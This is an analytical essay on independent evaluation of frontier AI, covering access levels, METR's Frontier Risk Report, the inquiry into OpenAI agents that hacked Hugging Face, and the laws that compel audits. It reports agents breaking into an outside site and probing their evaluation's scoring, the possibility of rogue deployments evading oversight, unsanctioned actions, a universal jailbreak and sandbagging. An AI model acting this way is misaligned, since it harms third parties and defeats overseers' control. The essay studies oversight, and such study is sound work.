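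The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is harder to classify. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It mentions that K3's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the institutes could run, but not how they gained access. They may have used the service that Moonshot offered everyone, or relied on a special arrangement. This no longer mattered for later tests once anyone could download the model.

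### Experiments on published weights

Outsiders can also use open weights for experiments on how models come to behave badly. Some of these experiments study emergent misalignment, in which a finished model, after further training on a narrow task, misbehaves on many unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for its causes by varying the training and examining what happened inside the models.

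They first tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved, but found none that clearly worked. Then they recorded the models' activations, the internal signals a model produces as it processes text. Activations from before the narrow training helped predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. The training also shifted the activations in similar ways on the narrow task and the unrelated questions, which may help explain why the bad behaviour spreads.

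Anyone with a model's weights can use these methods, contrary to Anthropic's 2023 claim that interpretability and fine-tuning require in-house development. The claim still holds for the newest closed models, whose weights outsiders do not have. If a kind of misbehaviour first appears in those models, researchers who rely on published weights have to wait until an open model shows it too.

### How long outsiders have to wait

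Several organisations have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones by comparing the dates of matching models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separates narrow cyber tasks, which test a single skill, from cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated network. Its result for the ranges comes from a passage quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

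| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | About 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, quoted by Clark, 2026 | GLM-5.2, long cyber attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

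GLM-5.2 appears three times with a different gap each time, so no single number describes how far open models are behind closed ones. AISI found a larger gap on long attacks than on narrow tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this fits a wider pattern in which open models look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. He has an interest in that conclusion, although the measurements are AISI's.

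The gap between Chinese and American models may be growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the research group Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cited a September estimate from Mozilla of three to six months, and projected that the gap could reach nine. The reasons it gave include new American export rules that make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and stronger efforts by American developers to prevent distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while commentators kept saying that China was catching up.

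How much a gap of this size hinders an outside researcher depends on how fast models improve. METR originally found that the length of task a model could complete doubled about every seven months. At that pace, an open model seven months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) said that progress might recently have outpaced the long-term trend, in which case a seven-month lag would leave open models further behind in capability.

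Even with half a year's delay, outsiders can study dangerous models. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the institutes gave K3 initial access to it. The result is still evidence of danger, but it came after the public could already use K3, whereas the UK institute's findings on GPT-5 came early enough for OpenAI to act on them before release.

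Researchers can avoid the wait by testing the newest closed models through the public interface, but they cannot alter these models or record their activations. They usually cannot switch off the safeguards to learn what the models could do without them. Tom's Hardware also reports that developers obscure their models' reasoning, partly because rivals could use it for distillation. A researcher without a developer's help therefore has to choose between testing a current model from the outside and fully inspecting an older one. Neither option gives access to models that a company uses only internally.

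### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

Testing a closed model as a customer carries a further risk, because the developer may forbid it. In March 2024 a group of researchers including Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and Kevin Klyman published an open letter about this. They explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into how their models could fail. The companies wrote these terms to stop malicious users and enforced them to varying degrees. But a researcher who broke them could lose an account or face legal action, and the fear of losing an account needed for other work alone could discourage testing.

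The letter asked developers for two voluntary commitments. They would promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close or restrict those researchers' accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). Researchers would still have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow the company's disclosure rules. Deciding who is acting in good faith is the hard part, and the researchers suggested that independent third parties could help, for example by reviewing suspensions.

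More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, but the developers' response was limited. OpenAI had already seen an early draft and extended its existing legal protections to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted deliberate stress tests of its interface but made no explicit legal promise. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) stated that none of the seven developers in the group's review offered comprehensive protection. It also noted that many prominent AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and had kept the promise unevenly. Because the brief draws on the group's original 2024 paper, it is weak evidence of what changed in between.

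Jailbreak tests of closed models that a developer forbids but tolerates depend on its cooperation. A safe harbour would also let anyone who followed its rules run these tests, though the company could later withdraw the protection. Someone who has already downloaded a model's weights can test it without an account that a company could suspend.

### Which tasks this work can support

The safe-harbour campaign shows how much norm-setting outside bodies can do without special help from developers. Its organisers found the problem by reading published policies and drawing on researchers' experience with the models, and then wrote a rule. They could also check compliance with much of the rule, because companies' terms are public and researchers can report being suspended.

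The model evaluations are similar in scope. METR and CAISI can find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in released models and propose rules based on what they find. They can check compliance with any rule about how a released model behaves, as well as many of the developer's claims about it. Like the imagined evaluator among careless developers, they cannot use these evaluations to check what a company does out of public view.

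This kind of work is weakest at getting rules adopted, because the developer still decides whether to change. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, but there is no evidence that CAISI's earlier criticism of DeepSeek was the reason. OpenAI did change its policy after reading the draft safe-harbour proposal. The researchers wrote it without OpenAI's help, but only OpenAI could put it into effect for its own models.

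## Outside work that needs some developer to cooperate

An outside body that needs more than a customer's account or a published model has to ask a developer for it. Often it wants a model that the public doesn't have, either because the model is weeks from release or because the company keeps it for its own staff. Developers also have versions of their models that they never sell, such as helpful-only models, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. By testing one, an evaluator can tell whether the finished model lacks an ability or has only been trained not to use it. Only the developer can switch off its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

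Evaluators also ask for a model's raw chain of thought, the unedited working it writes before it answers or acts. Developers of closed models tend to hide this from customers. Evaluators ask too for training records, which can show where a behaviour came from, and for interviews with staff, who can explain what the records mean.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining it with three levels. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they receive and how much time they have.

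| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, with raw reasoning, helpful-only versions and classifiers off | Broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, the developer's word on its own test results | At least 20 | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
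| AL2 | As AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's data and the probabilities behind each answer | As AL1, plus how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do, and where its safeguards fail under targeted attack |
| AL3 | As AL2, plus full access to the model's internal signals | As AL2, plus full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | The most accurate estimate, whether the model hides abilities, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

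AL1 gives an evaluator much more than a customer has, but the evaluator still learns only by asking questions and can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once per 1,000 attempts on average. The probability that an evaluator never sees it in *n* attempts is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 attempts and 5% for 3,000.

At AL2 the evaluator can calculate the chance instead. A model builds its answer from tokens and gives each one a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer of *k* tokens is therefore

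P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and the evaluator can read off all the factors in one pass. This only works for an answer that the evaluator has already thought of, and a harmful answer can take countless forms. Further training helps with that problem, because it can bring out abilities that no question had revealed.

At AL3, the evaluator can look for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Researchers have found this depth of access useful on open models. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, so its value there is still a projection. They think developers could already offer AL2.

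Actual access has often fallen short of AL1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to rely on existing tests because they cannot design new ones or repair those that fail. Extra documents hardly help if evaluators have no time to read them.

Developers have real reasons for caution. Someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a closed model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues believe that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and similar measures can handle most of these risks. But they inferred what companies currently offer from public documents, so private arrangements may be more generous than their access levels suggest.

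Even an evaluator with good access takes some things on trust. METR once relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo, propose a separate scale for audits of whole companies. They do not think anyone can yet carry out an audit at the top of that scale, which could rule out serious deception by the company.

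### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Developers use AI agents in their own work, often before the public can use the same models, and no customer can see what those agents do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that such agents might escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving. METR assessed the companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March, rather than a particular model before its release.

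METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which some of them would keep working without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

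METR also used evidence it could have gathered without the companies' help: its tests of public models, other published research, and system cards (the reports developers publish about their models). From this evidence alone, it could have argued that such agents might misbehave. But without the companies' help, it could not have tested the unreleased models, and it would have known much less about whether a company's monitoring would catch misbehavior.

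METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could be published. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. METR had more freedom than under some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

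In other respects the companies kept a lot of control. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. It could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying so.

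The right to leave silently makes the list of participants harder to interpret. A fifth company could have joined and left without readers knowing. Companies with bad results have the most reason to leave, so those that remain may look safer than the industry as a whole. There is no evidence that this happened, and the four named companies stayed despite an unflattering conclusion. But staying carried fairly little risk for each company, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them and no single one had to take the blame.

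METR acknowledges that it relies on good working relationships with developers, and that this influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but Emerson's account of power would predict this kind of unforced restraint.

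### The inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An outsider could therefore discover the attack without OpenAI's help, but could not read the agents' reasoning. The Decoder described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions, but METR and Redwood read the reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

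Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research for an analysis. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the work and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which both organisations published.

The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones the investigators had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one about whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught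 them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might account for much of what happened, but the investigators could not pursue it because the agreement excluded questions about training.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way is weak evidence of how common the behaviour was. After the investigators noted gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board.

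The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so this check could not reveal anything missing from both.

The extra time also let the investigators correct a misunderstanding. They had thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, referred to a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

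The investigators never got access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, having no access to the main model puts the inquiry below AL1, but the investigators did have about 1,300 records of raw reasoning.

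There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. OpenAI, which had supplied the evidence, also provided free credits for the analysis, and the investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

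OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators adjusted the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, but stated that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

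METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement calls. It still stood by its findings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

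### The final safeguards of GPT-5.5

The UK institute tested the abilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

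The cause was apparently technical. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions only a configuration issue, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the issue was in the deployed version. Neither account suggests OpenAI refused to let the institute test. OpenAI said its own testing confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the company's strongest to date. Both statements may be true, but Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

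The institute found the weakness but could not check the repair. To do that before the model's release, it needed a correctly configured copy of the final safeguards and enough time to test them. OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release for this testing. After the release, anyone with an account could try to break the public safeguards, as far as OpenAI's terms allowed, so cooperation would mainly have let the institute do this particular check earlier.

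The relationship seems to have continued after the critical result. In September 2026 AISI was still publishing results from tests of OpenAI's models, including a finding that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than its predecessors.

### Whether the developer has to be of a particular sort

In 2026, at least, an evaluator could get unreleased models and internal information from developers that were not founded to make AI safer. Google and Meta were large internet companies long before they trained frontier models, yet both agreed, like Anthropic, to share their most capable internal models with METR. METR's *Featured Research* also lists xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its work. OpenAI is harder to classify because it began as a nonprofit with a public mission, but the other companies are enough to support the conclusion.

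If Anthropic had disappeared just before METR's exercise began in February 2026 and the other companies had still taken part, METR could have assessed three companies instead of four and kept most of its general argument. The inquiry at OpenAI and the tests of GPT-5.5 did not involve Anthropic's models or need its consent. On this evidence, the outside bodies needed developers to cooperate but did not need a safety-motivated lab.

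An Anthropic staff member started a separate collaboration in which METR tested the company's internal monitoring from the inside. METR included findings from it in the Frontier Risk Report and said it would like to do the same at other companies. In this case, a safety-motivated lab apparently offered something that the others had not. But this is one case, and an employee initiated it, so it is weak evidence about what other developers would refuse.

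Safety-motivated labs do not reliably offer outside evaluators better terms. Evaluators had less than a week to test an Anthropic model. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Weeks earlier, both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence.

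Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that it redacts confidential information. If both descriptions are accurate, a new evaluator might have more freedom at OpenAI. The talks were still changing when Reuters reported on them, so this difference may not last. But a safety-motivated lab also has trade secrets to protect and may limit evaluators for the same reasons as its rivals.

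The defenders reply that Anthropic had first made outside assessment look normal. The Frontier Risk Report does not rule this out, because METR does not report which company agreed first or what persuaded the others.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a more obvious motive to let outsiders investigate. The attack was public and had a victim, and people would be more likely to believe an account that did not come from OpenAI alone. A company with no interest in safety would have had the same motive. But that motive would be weaker if nobody expected companies to let outsiders investigate, and safety-motivated labs may have helped create that expectation.

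### Whether voluntary evaluation is worth having

Some critics think these arrangements mainly improve the companies' image. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the Hugging Face inquiry on the forum LessWrong, complained that the team was too small, the questions were too narrow, and the analysis relied on a model involved in the attack. One argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny, because METR and Redwood needed its goodwill to get access again. This commenter praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted companies to accept the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, or face a law requiring it.

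A reader of METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report similarly concluded that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that labs' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

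Hashim's complaint about GPT-5.5 would apply even if evaluators could publish everything. He was glad that companies allow tests before release, but argued that these tests achieve little if the company can release the model regardless of the results.

METR does not deny most of the facts behind these complaints. It said its pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. It argues that the realistic alternative was worse. The four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before, and it hopes others can repeat the process. It also values entering an investigation early, while the company is still working out what happened. Other companies have less reason to volunteer if the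 first ones regret it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) claims that no outsider had previously assessed catastrophic risks from AI development as rigorously as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. METR is judging its own work, and there were few earlier assessments to compare it with. A more detached LessWrong reader defended the Hugging Face inquiry as limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

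The critics are right that redactions, silent exits and the evaluators' wish to stay on good terms with the companies tend to make published results more favourable to those companies. But these pressures also make unfavourable results more credible. METR reported publicly that agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, and the UK institute reported publicly that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours. When an evaluator reports no serious problem, the same pressures make the result less reassuring. Voluntary evaluation is therefore better at revealing dangers than at certifying that a model or company is safe, and a company that cites it as proof of safety is claiming too much.

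A company's concern for its image can also give evaluators some bargaining power. After the investigators noted gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts, the company supplied more than four times as many. It may have wanted better science, but it also had an interest in avoiding a public report that called its data incomplete. The extra transcripts helped to answer questions that OpenAI had already accepted, but this power did not extend to the questions that had been excluded.

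Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by acting together. In September 2026 they published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers signed it. Acting together is one of the ways Emerson listed to make an unequal relationship more equal. It fails if enough capable evaluators accept weaker conditions. Refusing such conditions is harder for METR, which relies on its ties to developers, than for Redwood, which says it could survive without such ties.

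## Whether law can take the place of cooperation

The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have refused to take part, and OpenAI did not have to invite anyone to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A legal duty removes the choice of whether to admit an outsider, but it usually leaves the company some choice about how well it cooperates: which assessor it hires, which documents it considers necessary, whether the assessor may take notes, and how much of the report the public can read.

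Even a weak legal duty makes refusal visible. METR had to let companies withdraw without telling the public, but if a law requires a published report every year, anyone can see when one is missing.

### The European Union's powers

Of the main European and American instruments, only the EU's AI Act already lets a public authority demand access to a frontier model. Article 91 allows the European Commission to request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

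Article 101 sets the fine for refusing at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The Commission has only had these powers since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how developers will behave when it uses them.

The developer chooses neither the assessor nor the questions in an Article 92 evaluation. But the Commission decides when an evaluation is worth doing, and an evaluator such as METR gains access under the article only if the Commission appoints it. The article does not provide for routine tests of every model before release.

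The EU's code of practice covers routine outside evaluation, but it does not specify how much access signatories must give, and they choose their own evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission can use Articles 91 and 92 against them. The code therefore still relies on cooperation, though a developer that cooperates badly may now face action from the regulator.

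### Illinois's audits

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and applies the audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

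The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention staff interviews or access to the models, so an auditor who wants either would have to argue that the right to materials covers it or ask the company to agree.

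The audit is also narrower than an evaluation of how dangerous a model is. The Act tells each company to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether the company has done so. Because each company sets the danger thresholds in its own framework, a company with lax thresholds could pass while a stricter one fails.

The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, whereas METR's readers did not always learn that something was missing. However, the state authorities receive the same redacted version. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The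 Act does exempt any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators apparently thought that the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit.

Penalties are low for companies of this size: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The penalty clause covers a failure to have the required audit, but does not separately mention keeping a document from the auditor. The attorney general, who alone can sue, would have to argue that an audit without the document was not the audit the law requires. A company that cares only about its own interests would withhold the document if

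B > pF + R

where B is what it gains by withholding, p is the chance of a fine, F is the fine, and R is the damage to its reputation. If p is one half, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, compared with €300 million for the €600 million fine in the European example. In Illinois, most of the deterrent would have to come from reputation.

The Act also lets the state get information without the company's consent, if an employee is willing to provide it. Employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents may tell the authorities about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law, and the company may not retaliate.

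### California's verifiers

California took a different approach with SB 813, which its governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law creates a legal status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside assessors that a public authority has recognised as competent and independent. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application rules by January 2028. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

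The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to use an IVO. An IVO that a developer turns away has no more access than it had before the law. The law does give developers a modest incentive, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have set up a new state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final version gives the work to an existing agency.

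### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would combine compulsory assessment with licensed IVOs. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO of its choice. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the assessment would go to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

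The IVO could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A developer that broke the rules on IVOs could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so withholding one document for a year could cost it up to $365 million.

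The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, also tries to deter IVOs from being lenient. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. Even an IVO chosen by the developer would therefore have a reason to report faults.

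The weak point is the standard the IVO applies. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether they do. IVOs applying for a licence would propose their own tests and methods, so a developer could look for the one whose methods suited it best.

Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 summary of the rules on frontier AI, reports that the federal proposals had yet to become law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports interest in AI legislation from both parties but describes its scope and timing as uncertain, since Democrats will control Congress and a Republican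 will hold the White House. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want it to override state laws like Illinois's, so a federal law might displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

Another bill would make the government itself the assessor. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also provides for early government access, but only if developers agree.

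### Who picks the assessor and who pays

| Instrument | Compels access? | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, when the Commission demands it | The Commission | The Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Only for developers that sign | The developer | The parties decide | In use since August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for a yearly audit | The developer | The developer | January 2028 |
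| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | Rules for IVOs due by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with an assessment every six months | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Not law |

In most of these arrangements, the company being assessed is also the assessor's client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the resulting ratings, which understated the risk.

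Kalkar and colleagues published their paper in November 2026, after a year of new laws, and still concluded that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Evaluators get access when a developer invites them or commissions the work, and either way the developer controls the terms. The laws have changed little so far. Of the five state laws in their survey, only Illinois's requires developers to be audited, and that requirement has not yet taken effect. Connecticut's sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia's orders a study, and a second California law requires AI auditors to register. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

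The paper is right about current American practice, but its survey leaves out the European Commission's powers, so its conclusion is too strong for Europe. Its authors also work in AI evaluation and could gain from a larger market for it.

They propose that developers pay a compulsory fee into a fund and that a separate administrator assign and pay the IVO, so that companies would finance the IVO without choosing it. American companies already pay a compulsory fee to finance the body that oversees their financial auditors. If a developer refused a request for information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An IVO that still lacked the evidence it needed could report that as its finding, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

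### Whether regulators need the developers' expertise

Defenders of the "someone must build" argument can object that a regulator could not write workable rules without the developers' help. The field does lack settled standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management standards for AI predate frontier models, and that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. The Illinois law tells companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the industry a say in what the law demands. In California, the working groups that advise on the state's criteria must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff.

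Part of this expertise is general skill, such as knowing how to train a model or test its safeguards. People take that skill with them when they change jobs, as the UK institute's recruits from DeepMind did. A regulator that hires them depends on there being an industry where they could learn, but it does not need their former employer's permission. The ideas can also come from outside the developers, as when METR prototyped the scaling policy.

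Knowledge of a particular company's systems is harder to get. A law can compel the company to hand over documents, but they may be useless without someone to explain them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data. Despite having official authority, the state's auditor general could not get credible, complete data from the agency on time, and later audits suffered.

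A regulator can reduce this problem by consulting several developers. If one claims that a safeguard is impossible, an engineer from a rival that already uses it can say otherwise. This works less well when all the companies benefit from the same weak rule. The objection therefore shows that regulators need some cooperation from people inside the industry, especially on technical details, but not that those people must work for a safety-motivated lab.

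### Whether such laws need the developers' support

The other objection is that laws of this kind pass only if developers back them, so they still depend on cooperation, only earlier. Some evidence supports this. Advocates pushed for compulsory audits in the earlier California and New York laws on frontier AI, but neither law kept them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's bill, which OpenAI supported, did pass. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed the federal plan for independent audits.

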